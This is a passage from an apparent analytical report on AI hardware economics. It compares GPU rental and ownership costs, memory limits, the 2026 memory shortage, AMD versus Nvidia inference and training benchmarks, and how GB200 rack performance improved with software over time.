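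Longer contexts need more cache, so the idea is plausible, but most of the rise came before the release. An earlier post by Tunguz gives a Blackwell price of $4.08 on 13 April, so about two-thirds of the increase since early March had happened ten days before OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. The same post says the price had risen 48% in 60 days, which implies about $2.75 in mid-February. Rents must then have fallen by about 16% by early March, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Large laboratories get most of their capacity on long contracts, and Ornn's index measures short-term rentals, so the index may not reflect any chips OpenAI rented before announcing GPT-5.5.

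The memory sizes don't support the claim well either. A B200 has 180 GB, only 28% more than an H200, and AMD's MI300X has more than either. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5's cache, but a million tokens at 0.33 MB each would take 328 GB. One B200 or H200 couldn't hold that, but a server with eight of either could.

Rents for chips with little memory rose too. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that posted rates for the newest chips roughly doubled in the year to May, while rates for the H100, H200 and A100 stayed in a narrow band. The newest chips included Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card, and customers renting one were not after memory for very long contexts. Posted rates lag the market, though, and H100 contract prices had already risen sharply by March.

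Later prices also count against Tunguz's conclusion that older chips lose value when new models need new hardware. 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) summarises a report by the investment firm a16z, in which H200 rents rose 143% between the start of the year and October, the largest rise of any chip covered. B200 rents rose 111%. The B200 cost about 57% more to rent than the H200 in late April and 38% more in late November.

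A general shortage explains these movements better, since SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. Some of the agents that added to demand surely use long contexts, so memory may have contributed to demand for Blackwell. But the rental data don't isolate that contribution, so a forecaster shouldn't add a separate rise in Blackwell rents for each long-context release.

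### Memory per chip and per rack

Memory per chip has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) summarises an Epoch AI study of 47 accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. Peak FLOP/s doubled about every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, FLOP/s grows 4.5-fold in five years and capacity grows 2.4-fold, so memory per FLOP/s falls by almost half.

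Recent chips only partly fit the trend. From the A100 of 2020 to Nvidia's Rubin of 2026, BF16 speed grew 12.8 times, bandwidth 9.6 times and capacity 3.6 times. All the capacity growth came after the H100, which has the same 80 GB as the A100. From the H100 to Rubin, capacity grew almost as fast as BF16 speed, which rose fourfold, and bandwidth grew faster than either. FP8 speed, however, grew nearly ninefold, so a forecaster who counts FP8 operations will see memory falling behind much more than one who counts BF16 operations.

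Chipmakers have also increased the memory a model can use by linking more chips. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, and one with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes. A rack with 72 GB200 chips has about 13 terabytes, and a Rubin rack has about 21 terabytes. Memory in the largest standard unit grew about 32-fold from the H100 server to the Rubin rack, and a factor of nine came from the larger number of chips.

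Pooling memory across chips works only if the links between them are fast. According to Adrian, Nvidia's NVLink connection on the H100 carries about seven times as much data as PCIe 5.0, the ordinary connection inside a server. NVLink is still much slower than the chip's own memory, and it takes months before software for a new rack makes good use of the links.

DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, which take 671 GB at 8 bits. That is slightly more than a server with eight H100s can hold, so running the model in its original 8-bit format requires a second server. A server with eight H200s has the same peak FLOP/s but can hold the weights with 457 GB to spare. On a Rubin rack the weights take about 3% of the memory, so the memory left over is almost proportional to total capacity.

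A forecast of serving capacity therefore has to include how many chips share a model. Once the weights take up only a small part of the chips' combined memory, FLOP/s and bandwidth give a reasonable estimate. For old eight-chip servers running very large models, that estimate can be far too high, because the weights leave too little memory to serve enough users at once.

### The memory shortage of 2026

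Memory also limits how many accelerators manufacturers can build. SemiAnalysis listed HBM, ordinary server memory and flash storage among the parts in short supply in spring 2026, along with TSMC's most advanced chip-manufacturing capacity. The shortages of HBM and server memory are connected because both use DRAM, which is stacked in HBM. The memory maker Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, a common type of server memory.

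Server-memory prices rose sharply early in the year and were still rising in autumn. On 21 October, 华商网 reported that DDR5 prices had risen another 15% in a week and that suppliers were cancelling old orders.

If HBM is the scarcest part, it sets a ceiling on production:

Maximum number of accelerators = HBM available ÷ HBM per accelerator

JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to grow by 43% in 2027. If memory per chip also grows by 24%, the average yearly rate from the A100 to Rubin, manufacturers will need 77% more HBM. If they can get only 50% more, shipments could grow by 21%, to 19.7 million chips instead of 23.3 million. The 50% is an assumption, chosen to show how much shipments depend on memory supply.

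When HBM supply limits chip production, putting more memory in each chip reduces the total FLOP/s that the industry can build. The HBM in 1,000 H200s is enough for about 1,760 H100s, which together have 76% more FLOP/s. Using the memory in H200s could still be better for serving large models. A forecaster who divides HBM supply by the wrong memory size per chip would get both the number of chips and their total FLOP/s wrong.

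Higher memory prices also raise the cost of ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt data centre costs $30 billion. If more expensive memory raised that cost by 10%, it would add about $720 million to the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion, and a dollar would buy about 8% less compute. Server makers' mark-ups on memory could make the increase larger.

Forecasters who start from purchase prices set before the shortage should add this increase. Those who start from current rents shouldn't, because rents already reflect the clusters that operators delayed or abandoned.

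### Smaller caches

Developers can reduce the need for memory by changing the model or its number formats, so a fixed memory requirement per user is an unsafe assumption in a forecast covering several years. Llama 2 70B already saves memory by sharing eight key-value heads among its 64 query heads, which produce the lists of numbers that the model compares with stored keys. If each query head had its own key-value head, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token, and an H100 would have room for fewer than 4,000 tokens.

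DeepSeek's V3 compresses the keys and values of each layer into 576 numbers per token. With 61 layers and 16-bit values, the cache takes 0.07 MB per token, about a fifth of Llama's figure, though V3 has almost ten times as many weights. In some other models, most layers use only recent tokens, so the cache in those layers stops growing. This saves a lot of memory in long conversations, but the model can lose details from earlier in the text.

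Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size, usually with little loss of quality. An H100 running the 70-billion-parameter model would then have room for 61,000 tokens and an H200 for 433,000. Both figures double, so the ratio between them is still seven. Storing the weights in 4 bits reduces the ratio to 2.4, because the weights then take 35 GB, leaving 45 GB on the H100 and 106 GB on the H200.

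Cache compression can therefore lower the value of an H200 even when the headroom ratio doesn't change. Once an H100 can hold the caches of enough users to keep its processor busy, more memory adds little output. It is hard to tell how far compression has reduced the industry's demand for memory, because developers can use the saved memory for longer contexts. If a new method cuts the cache per token to a fifth of its size and agents then work with contexts five times as long, each user needs as much memory as before.

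## AMD's MI300X: more memory, few sellers

AMD's MI300X, which came out in late 2023, has more memory than the H100 or H200 and costs less to own. Yet in spring 2025 it cost at least as much to rent as an H200, because few cloud companies offered it.

### The case on paper

The MI300X has 2.4 times the H100's memory, 1.6 times its memory bandwidth and 1.3 times its peak speed in both BF16 and FP8. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI300X* estimates that owning one costs a neocloud $1.16 an hour, against $1.55 for an H100. A dollar spent on owning an MI300X therefore buys 77% more peak BF16 arithmetic than a dollar spent on owning an H100, a gain equal to almost two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 37% a year.

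*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) found that, in clusters of about 16,000 chips, nearly 40% of AMD's saving over the H200 came from cheaper networking.

Eight MI300Xs in one server have 1,536 GB of memory, compared with 640 GB for eight H100s. DeepSeek's V3 is just too large for the H100 server but fits in the AMD server with 865 GB to spare. Meta's Llama 3 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it also fits in the AMD server but not the H100 server. Nvidia closed much of this gap in 2024 with the H200, whose eight-chip server can hold either model.

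### The training tests of December 2024

Patel and colleagues spent five months measuring how much of the rated speed a customer could get. They began with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, and used matrix sizes from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Speeds are in trillion FLOP/s.

| Chip and format | Rated peak | Measured | Share of peak |
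|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| MI300X, BF16 | 1,307 | 620 | 47% |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X, FP8 | 2,615 | 990 | 38% |

At the ownership costs above, using measured BF16 speeds reduces AMD's advantage per dollar from 77% to 15%. The MI300X needed special software to reach its measured speed. One of AMD's principal engineers wrote the installation script, which had about 60 commands and took five hours to run, while the H100 needed only a standard public release.

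The researchers then trained four models on single servers: a GPT model with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, a four-layer piece of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. They tested the MI300X with the public version, a nightly build and the engineer's custom build of PyTorch, the usual programming library for training. The H100 and H200 trained every model faster than the MI300X did with any of the three.

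Shortly before publication, AMD asked for a delay so that the researchers could include an experimental build. In BF16, that build beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama models, but it lost on the GPT model and was slightly behind the H100 on Mistral. When the researchers linked two servers, the H100 was 10% to 25% faster. No public release included the experimental build's code, so an ordinary customer in 2024 would have seen the worse results.

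Some of the failures were basic. For a couple of months that summer, AMD's version of the standard attention function, which compares tokens, ran at less than 2% of the chip's peak. Training in FP8 crashed until AMD's engineers fixed it. A tuning feature that AMD recommended leaked more than 25 GB of memory. Several AMD teams helped the researchers fix such problems, while Nvidia assigned one engineer, whom they hardly needed.

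AMD responded quickly. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, April 2025) reported that the company had sped up its software work and begun to pay more attention to outside developers.

### The inference comparison of May 2025

The MI300X should be better suited to serving models than to training them, because serving depends more on memory. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, tested Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format, and Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3 in 8-bit format. They served the Llama models with vLLM and DeepSeek with SGLang, both open-source programs. On the H200, they also ran the Llama models with Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM. For each chip, they gradually added users and recorded the tokens produced per second and the time each request took.

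On Llama 3 405B, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the H100 barely reached 400 tokens per second when requests had to finish within 150 seconds. The MI300X beat it, and for requests that finished within 40 seconds, it also beat the H200 running vLLM. But when the H200 ran TensorRT-LLM instead, it produced almost 1,000 tokens per second and outperformed every other chip in the main comparison, including the MI300X.

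The results for an owner's cost per million tokens were equally mixed. AMD's chips were the cheapest for Llama 3 70B when users wanted very fast answers, and they were cheaper than the H100 for Llama 3 405B. On DeepSeek V3, the H200 was faster and cheaper than the MI300X. AMD's upgraded MI325X gave 20% to 30% more output per dollar than the H200 when summarising long texts at moderate speed, but it shipped in volume a quarter after the B200, and most customers chose the B200.

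Engineers from AMD and Nvidia had to supply settings, because the serving programs had too many options to test them all. A quarter of the models Chen and colleagues checked failed accuracy tests on AMD's software. Nvidia had trouble too, because neither vLLM nor SGLang had stable support for its B200 yet.

### Owning against renting

In spring 2025, more than 100 neoclouds rented out Nvidia chips for less than six months at a time, but only a handful offered AMD chips. On a one-month contract, an H200 cost about $2.50 an hour and an MI300X cost more. Chen and colleagues calculated that the MI300X would have had to rent for about $1.90 an hour to compete on chat, and $2.10 to $2.40 on reasoning or summarising. They concluded that Nvidia chips were always better value for short-term renters, even on work where AMD chips were better value for owners.

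One throughput figure per chip shows the reversal. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip comparison* reports that, when each user of this open OpenAI model gets 89 tokens per second, an MI300X produces 5,144 tokens per second in total and an H100 produces 6,413. The table assumes that both chips rent for $2.50.

| | MI300X | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of tokens per hour | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| Cost per hour, owned | $1.16 | $1.55 |
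| Cost per million tokens, owned | $0.063 | $0.067 |
| Cost per hour, rented | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Cost per million tokens, rented | $0.135 | $0.108 |

An owner pays 7% less per token with the MI300X, and a renter pays 25% more. For a renter, the AMD chip is the cheaper choice only if:

AMD rent ÷ Nvidia rent < AMD tokens per hour ÷ Nvidia tokens per hour

The right-hand side is 0.80 here, so the MI300X would have to rent for less than about $2.00. The threshold depends on the speed each user gets. At 194 tokens per second per user, the H100 produces about 2.5 times as many tokens as the MI300X, and even someone who owns the chips pays twice as much per token with AMD.

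Chen and colleagues' word "always" was probably too strong even at the time. Less than two weeks after they published, DigitalOcean's *AMD Developer Cloud GPU Pricing* listed the MI300X at $1.99 an hour. In June, Artificial Analysis (2025), which independently tests AI models and hardware, found that the MI300X had a lower cost per token than Nvidia's chips when many users shared a system.

AMD itself was renting about 4,000 MI300Xs from cloud companies for roughly $1.50 an hour each, well below the market rate. Some of those deals may have been unusual, because AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, the largest cloud specialising in AMD chips. But they suggest that a seller could accept much less than $2.50 an hour from a large, steady customer.

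### AMD's software and the MI355X in 2026

AMD's newer MI355X competes with Nvidia's B200. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, recall that in 2024 SemiAnalysis gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia. By July 2026 they gave it a great chance, provided it fixed its slow rack production and its shortage of chips for software testing. In one case, under 30 days of software fixes made the model Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times faster on AMD hardware, though a gain that large also means the first version was very poor.

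Some of the remaining faults make answers less accurate as well as slower. Until March 2026, one way of running DeepSeek R1 across several AMD servers scored almost zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed that, but in July another setup scored about 80% at one load, compared with 94% at others. A benchmark that counted only tokens would not have detected either fault.

Nvidia and AMD each publish comparisons that favour their own chips. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects to a cost-per-token chart that Nvidia showed at its spring 2026 conference. Nvidia had used FP4 and a technique in which the model drafts several tokens at once. With FP8 and no drafting, AMD found that the MI355X was cheaper per token than Nvidia's GB300 rack under heavy load. AMD's settings aren't neutral either, since a customer who can use FP4 and drafting has good reason to.

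In SemiAnalysis' tests from early 2026, Patel and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200. In the FP8 number format, the MI355X was competitive on cost when both chips ran SGLang, but it fell behind when the B200 ran Nvidia's own software.

More recent results come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs MI355X*, *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs MI355X* and *Llama 3.3 70B B200 vs MI355X*. The table compares the MI355X with the B200 at both ownership cost and rental price. Ownership costs a hyperscaler $1.50 an hour for the MI355X and $1.73 for the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*. Average on-demand rents in July 2026 were $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026).

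| Model | Tokens per second per user | MI355X output as a share of B200 output | MI355X cost per token against B200, owned | Same, rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | 80 | 130% | 33% lower | 54% lower |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87 | 99% | 13% lower | 39% lower |
| DeepSeek R1 | 230 | 61% | 41% higher | 2% lower |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 66% | 32% higher | 8% lower |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61 | 54% | 61% higher | 12% higher |

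Relative to Nvidia, AMD is now a better deal for renters than for owners, the reverse of spring 2025. The MI355X's rent is 40% lower than the B200's, but its ownership cost is only 13% lower. In two of the five rows, the B200 is the better choice for an owner and the MI355X is the better choice for a renter.

Other tests give differing results for the MI355X's output. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a token costs an owner 2.6 times as much on the MI355X as on the B200 at the slowest of three speeds, but 18% less at the fastest. Signal65, a consultancy, tested AMD chips that TensorWave provided and measured the MI355X at 86% of the B200's output on Kimi K2.6. It concluded that the MI355X gave renters 1.42 times as many tokens per dollar, an advantage that comes entirely from the chip's lower rent.

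The next chip, the MI455X, had no public benchmark results of this kind when Shan and colleagues wrote in July. Its FP8 peak is 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 17,500 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin. But its instruction set differs from the MI355X's, so AMD must rewrite much of its optimised code. Developers had run four models on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results. A forecaster who assumes the MI455X will reach the same share of its peak as Rubin would repeat the mistake investors made with the MI300X.

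### Sellers and prices in late 2026

Nvidia's rental market is thin, and AMD's is much thinner. The median advertised H100 price in October covered 36 listings, and CF Benchmarks' draft H100 index draws on 15 providers. For the MI355X, the best recent figure is Signal65's average across four surveyed providers. If the four count equally, a one-dollar price cut by one of them lowers the average by 25 cents.

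SemiAnalysis has no composite rental index for any AMD chip. In its public table of contract prices, the latest AMD entries date from November 2025, while most of the Nvidia entries run to March 2026.

The range of AMD prices is therefore hard to establish. The four B200 prices in early December ran from $6.62 to $8.92. July's MI355X price of $4.71 would be 29% to 47% lower, but AMD's rental prices may have changed since July.

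Ownership costs can also be mistaken for rents. SemiAnalysis' page on the MI300X lists hourly cloud costs starting at $0.95, but these figures come from its cost-of-ownership model. The one-month rental rate in spring 2025 was more than twice that, so a forecaster who took $0.95 for a market rent would overestimate how many MI300X hours a dollar could rent.

### AMD chips in a price-performance forecast

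The choice of price can change whether the MI300X looks better or worse than the H100. Using peak speeds and ownership costs, the MI300X gives 77% more BF16 arithmetic per dollar. Using the same costs but the speeds measured in 2024, it gives 15% more. At those measured speeds, it gives 14% less if both chips rent for $2.50 an hour. On Epoch AI's trend, these differences correspond to a lead of almost two years, a lead of five months, and a lag of about six months, respectively.

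With so few sellers, the MI300X's rental price is a poor guide to what the chip costs or how useful it is. In spring 2025, the rent was more than twice a neocloud's estimated cost of ownership. It was also above the $1.90 to $2.40 that the chip's output was worth to a renter who could choose an H200 instead. But a forecast based only on ownership costs would understate what a start-up pays if it can only rent.

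Leaving AMD out of a forecast would have mattered little for 2024, when AMD had a mid-single-digit share of the market for data-centre GPUs. If 5% of spending went to chips that gave 15% more output per dollar, leaving them out would understate average price-performance by less than 1%. The bias grows with AMD's share and its advantage. The MI355X gives an owner running coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro 50% more output per dollar. If a fifth of spending went to chips with that advantage, leaving them out would understate the average by 9%.

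Rental data would miss most of that growth. Large companies such as Meta buy AMD chips directly, and Anthropic's planned 2 gigawatts won't pass through the short-term market. A forecast of total compute should count these chips using data on shipments or announced power capacity.

According to Shan and colleagues, AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta stock that could be worth about 105% of what they pay for their chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. A forecaster converting a capital budget into a number of chips should still use the invoice price, because the customer has to pay that amount in cash. The stock could bring the customer's final cost per token close to zero, but that depends on AMD's share price and doesn't show what the chips cost to make or run.

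### Did the rent reflect weak software?

The MI300X's scarcity on the rental market may have been justified. Customers avoided the chip because its software was poor, so few clouds had a reason to stock it. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft, which had bought the MI300X, skipped AMD's next two chips because of unreliable memory and poor software. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI300X* shows the H200 producing 3.6 times as many tokens per chip. At that ratio, an MI300X would have to rent for $0.70 to compete with an H200 at $2.50, and $0.70 is less than the MI300X costs to own. However, the gap depends heavily on the Nvidia chip, since SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H100 vs MI300X* shows the H100 only 31% ahead at a similar speed.

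Weak software explains why there were few sellers, but on its own it should have made rents low. Chen and colleagues blame the high rents on a lack of competition. Idle chips could also explain them. If a chip costs a neocloud $1.16 an hour but is rented only half the time, the neocloud has to charge $2.32 to break even, so $2.50 would be close to the cost of serving a small market. AMD's own $1.50 rate fits both explanations, because a large, steady customer like AMD has more bargaining power and leaves fewer hours unsold.

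The sceptic's case is stronger for 2026. The MI355X's 40% discount is much larger than its cost advantage, which suggests renters want compensation for software problems. Moving from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to AMD's ROCm takes engineering time. A customer renting 100 chips for a month would save about $226,000 at July's prices, but a difficult move could use up much of that saving. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, the same work would cost a tiny share of the saving.

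The discount is therefore evidence of what small, short-term customers think of AMD's software, and large buyers may value the chips differently. AI agents may also be making it easier to switch to AMD. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, has described using Claude to get the company's serving software running on AMD chips over a weekend. If small customers could switch as easily, those running DeepSeek R1 at moderate speed should be willing to pay almost as much for an MI355X as for a B200, and AMD rental prices could rise by more than half with no change in the hardware.

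## GB200 racks: the delay between launch and full performance

Weak software hurt AMD's chips most, but Nvidia's chips also take months to reach full performance. This software lag is the time between a chip's first deliveries and when software can use most of its capability. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack had a long lag. Hardware faults held up the racks until spring 2025, and engineers were still making large software improvements in autumn 2026. A forecast that assumes new chips run at their mature speed from the day they ship will overestimate how much work they do.

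### From announcement to volume shipments

On 18 March 2024, Nvidia announced the Blackwell generation and promised to cut the cost and energy of running language models by a factor of up to 25. Nvidia also claims that the GB200 rack has 30 times the H100's output in serving and four times its speed in training. The serving figure is for prompts of 32,768 tokens and 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. The training figure compares two clusters of about 33,000 chips, each training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. A GB200 chip has only about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in BF16, so a fourfold gain requires the rack to use a larger share of its peak speed or fewer bits per number.

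Patel and Nishball (2024), in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, questioned Nvidia's 30-fold claim within weeks. They objected that Nvidia had compared the worst case for its older chips, in FP8, with a reasonable case for the GB200, in FP4. They also noted that the H100 had been a poor improvement on the A100 in performance per dollar because it cost so much more.

Heat was the first practical problem. Late in 2024, the chips overheated when linked 72 to a rack, and Nvidia asked suppliers for several design changes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72 GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat*. Some customers already had early units, The Decoder's *Nvidia reportedly faces thermal challenges with 72-chip Blackwell server racks* reports. In January 2025, news came that large customers had postponed or cancelled orders because the first racks overheated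 and had faulty connections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments*.

Volume shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025, about a year after the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* describes the liquid cooling leaks and software bugs that suppliers had to deal with during that time. Forecasters should treat this delay separately from the software lag that follows it, because racks with immature software still add some capacity, while unshipped racks add none.

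### Training on H100s and GB200s in August 2025

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that five months after volume shipments of GB200 racks began, even the most advanced laboratories and cloud companies weren't yet able to complete a large training run on them. All frontier-scale training still ran on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs.

A hyperscaler paid about $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server with its share of networking and storage, or $31,000 per chip. A GB200 rack cost $3.9 million on the same basis, or $54,000 per chip. After adding running costs, Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, so it had to train models more than 1.6 times as fast to be better value. If an H100 runs at 54% of its BF16 peak, the best result in their tests, a GB200 has to reach about 34% of its own peak to match it on value.

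Patel and Nishball counted downtime and lost engineering time as part of the GB200's cost. The copper backplane that connects the 72 chips was still unreliable after long testing, and engineers lacked good tools for finding the faults. If a GB200 trained twice as fast as an H100 and cost 1.6 times as much, it would do 25% more work per dollar. It would lose that advantage if faults stopped it for a fifth of the time while the H100 kept running.

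The H100 itself had improved long after its launch. Tests on 128 H100s, training a model the size of GPT-3 with successive versions of Nvidia's software, gave these results:

| Format | Utilisation, January 2024 | Utilisation, December 2024 | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | 57% |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 34% |

The hardware was the same throughout. At $1.42 per chip-hour, the cost of training in FP8 fell from 72 cents per million tokens to 54 cents. Patel and Nishball date this period to the H100's second year of mass deployment, so at the end of its first year the chip trained in BF16 at about 63% of the speed it reached a year later. The gains nearly stopped after that, and training speed for the small Llama 3 8B model rose only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

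The tests were run under favourable conditions because they used Nvidia's own cluster and training software. On Llama 3 405B, they reached 54% of the BF16 peak with 2,304 H100s, whereas Meta reached 41% when it trained the model on 16,000. Meta's result is close to the 40% assumed for the 10^26 FLOP run.

Patel and Nishball expected GB200 software to improve considerably by the end of 2025. CoreWeave has since reported a DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark that took two minutes, but a test that short can't show whether a rack will run for weeks without a fault.

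### How InferenceX measures cost per token

The fullest public record of how the GB200's serving performance improved is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, explain that they set up the tests to run every night because serving software changes every few days, so a benchmark run only once soon goes out of date.

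Each test loads a model onto one type of chip and keeps a fixed number of requests in progress. In the original tests, the inputs were random text, and inputs and answers were each about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long, to represent chat, reasoning and summarising. InferenceX then repeats the test with more users at once and with different ways of dividing the model among chips. Each run measures how many tokens per second each user receives and how many each chip produces in total.

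Larger batches raise a chip's total output but lower the speed each user gets. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, a B200 produces 5,215 tokens per second when each user gets 45 per second, but only 1,429 when each user gets 97. Roughly doubling the speed per user cuts total output by 73%, so the cost per million tokens rises from $0.092 to $0.34. InferenceX keeps the settings that no other setting beats on both measures and compares chips at the same speed per user.

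Converting this output into a cost per token requires an assumed hourly cost. SemiAnalysis estimates this cost for hyperscalers and large neoclouds that own their chips, and for customers who rent for three years and pay 25% in advance. At launch, the figures for owners assumed the chips would last four years. In July 2026 its estimate for hyperscalers was $1.17 an hour for the H100, about $1.73 for the B200, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. At the GB300's one-year rental price of $6.75 an hour, each token would cost almost three times as much as at the hyperscaler estimate.

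The results leave out downtime and idle hours. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD also supply many of the settings, so InferenceX shows what experts can get from a chip, which may be more than an ordinary customer gets. On the other hand, its random prompts prevent the software from reusing earlier work, and that reuse saves a lot of computation in real conversations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) addresses this by adding a test that replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, including their pauses and helper agents. The median input in these sessions is 142,000 tokens.

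### The 30-fold claim against measured results

The table compares Nvidia's announced gain with later measurements on DeepSeek R1. The October 2025 rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the February 2026 rows from Patel and colleagues. The last two rows combine the costs per token in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* with the hourly costs of the two chips.

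| Date | GB200 compared with | Measure | Tokens per second per user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (announced) | H100 | Output | 20 | 30× |
| October 2025 | Other chips tested | Tokens per dollar | 35 | 4× |
| October 2025 | H200 | Tokens per megawatt | 30 | 8× |
| February 2026 | H100 | Output per chip | 75 | up to 55× |
| February 2026 | H100 | Output per chip | 116 | up to 98× |
| July 2026 costs | H100 | Output per chip | 54 | 11× |
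| July 2026 costs | H100 | Output per chip | 100 | 32× |

Patel and colleagues concluded from the 98-fold result that Nvidia had promised too little, which is true for fast service but probably not for the slow service in Nvidia's claim. The gain shrinks as the speed per user falls. At 40 tokens per second, the slowest speed for which they give a figure, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, or roughly 15 times as many per chip. At Nvidia's 20 tokens per second, the gain would probably be smaller. Nvidia also assumed much longer prompts. The February results compare the GB200 in FP4 with the H100 in FP8, while the last two rows use FP8 for both chips.

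Most of the gain depends on software that treats the rack as one machine. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks. If 32 chips share one copy of the model, each reads about 21 GB of weights per step, compared with about 84 GB in an eight-chip server. But the 32 chips must constantly send tokens to one another. Each chip can send 900 GB per second inside the rack, while the usual network between servers carries 50 to 100 GB per second. Engineers had to write the code for this exchange and tune it for each model, so the rack's advantage appeared gradually.

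### Cost per token by generation

The table shows a hyperscaler's costs per million tokens for DeepSeek R1 in FP8, based on July 2026 hourly costs, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Some cells are empty because SemiAnalysis compared the B200 and the GB200 with the H100 at slightly different speeds.

| Tokens per second per user | H100 | B200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
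| 45 | $0.44 | $0.092 | – |
| 54 | $0.59 | – | $0.082 |
| 71 | $1.16 | $0.17 | – |
| 77 | $1.45 | – | $0.091 |
| 97 | $2.11 | $0.34 | – |
| 100 | $2.18 | – | $0.11 |

At around 50 tokens per second, the rack is only slightly cheaper than the B200, which customers buy in ordinary eight-chip servers. Near 100 tokens per second, the rack costs about a third as much as the B200.

Newer chips aren't always cheaper. On Kimi K2.5 at 141 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis puts the GB300 at $0.83 and the older GB200 at $0.70. Costs can also differ within a generation. For DeepSeek R1 in FP4 at 167 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.14 for the GB300 rack and $0.37 for the eight-chip B300 server. At 240 tokens per second, the two cost almost the same.

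The order reverses for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 200 tokens per second, the cost is $5.92 on the GB200, $2.10 on the GB300 and, as the SemiAnalysis figures imply, about $2.15 on the B200. Some of this gap may never close. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* explains that the GB300's extra memory allows a way of dividing the model that doesn't fit on the GB200. At mid-range speeds, this gives the GB300 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to immature software would expect too much later improvement from the GB200.

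Results for the Rubin rack began to appear in July 2026. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analysed figures that CoreWeave had measured on a pre-production rack and that SemiAnalysis had not verified. They estimated that owning a Rubin chip cost $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200, but tokens cost about a third less on Rubin at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and two-thirds less at 200 to 250. Only Rubin could run the model at 350 tokens per second per user, at $4.18 per million output tokens. The table above counts input tokens too, and with eight input tokens for every output token, $4.18 is equivalent to about $0.46 per million tokens.

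Nvidia's figures for Rubin are much higher. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, from August 2026, reports token costs up to 35 times lower than the GB300's for coding agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result. Ratios this large can arise when an older rack runs near its top speed, where its output collapses. In CoreWeave's test, Rubin's advantage over the GB300 was largest at the GB300's highest workable speed.

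### Gains on the same chip after launch

CoreWeave's test also shows how much the GB200 had improved since 2025. At 150 tokens per second, tokens cost about an eighth as much on Rubin as on a GB200 with 2025 software. Against a GB200 with July 2026 software, they cost two-thirds as much at 100 tokens per second and a third as much at 200. The GB200's cost per token at 150 must therefore have fallen by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.3. It fell by a factor of about 1.7 at 200 tokens per second and about 1.4 at low speeds. CoreWeave measured the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis the 2026 ones, so differences in testing may account for part of the change.

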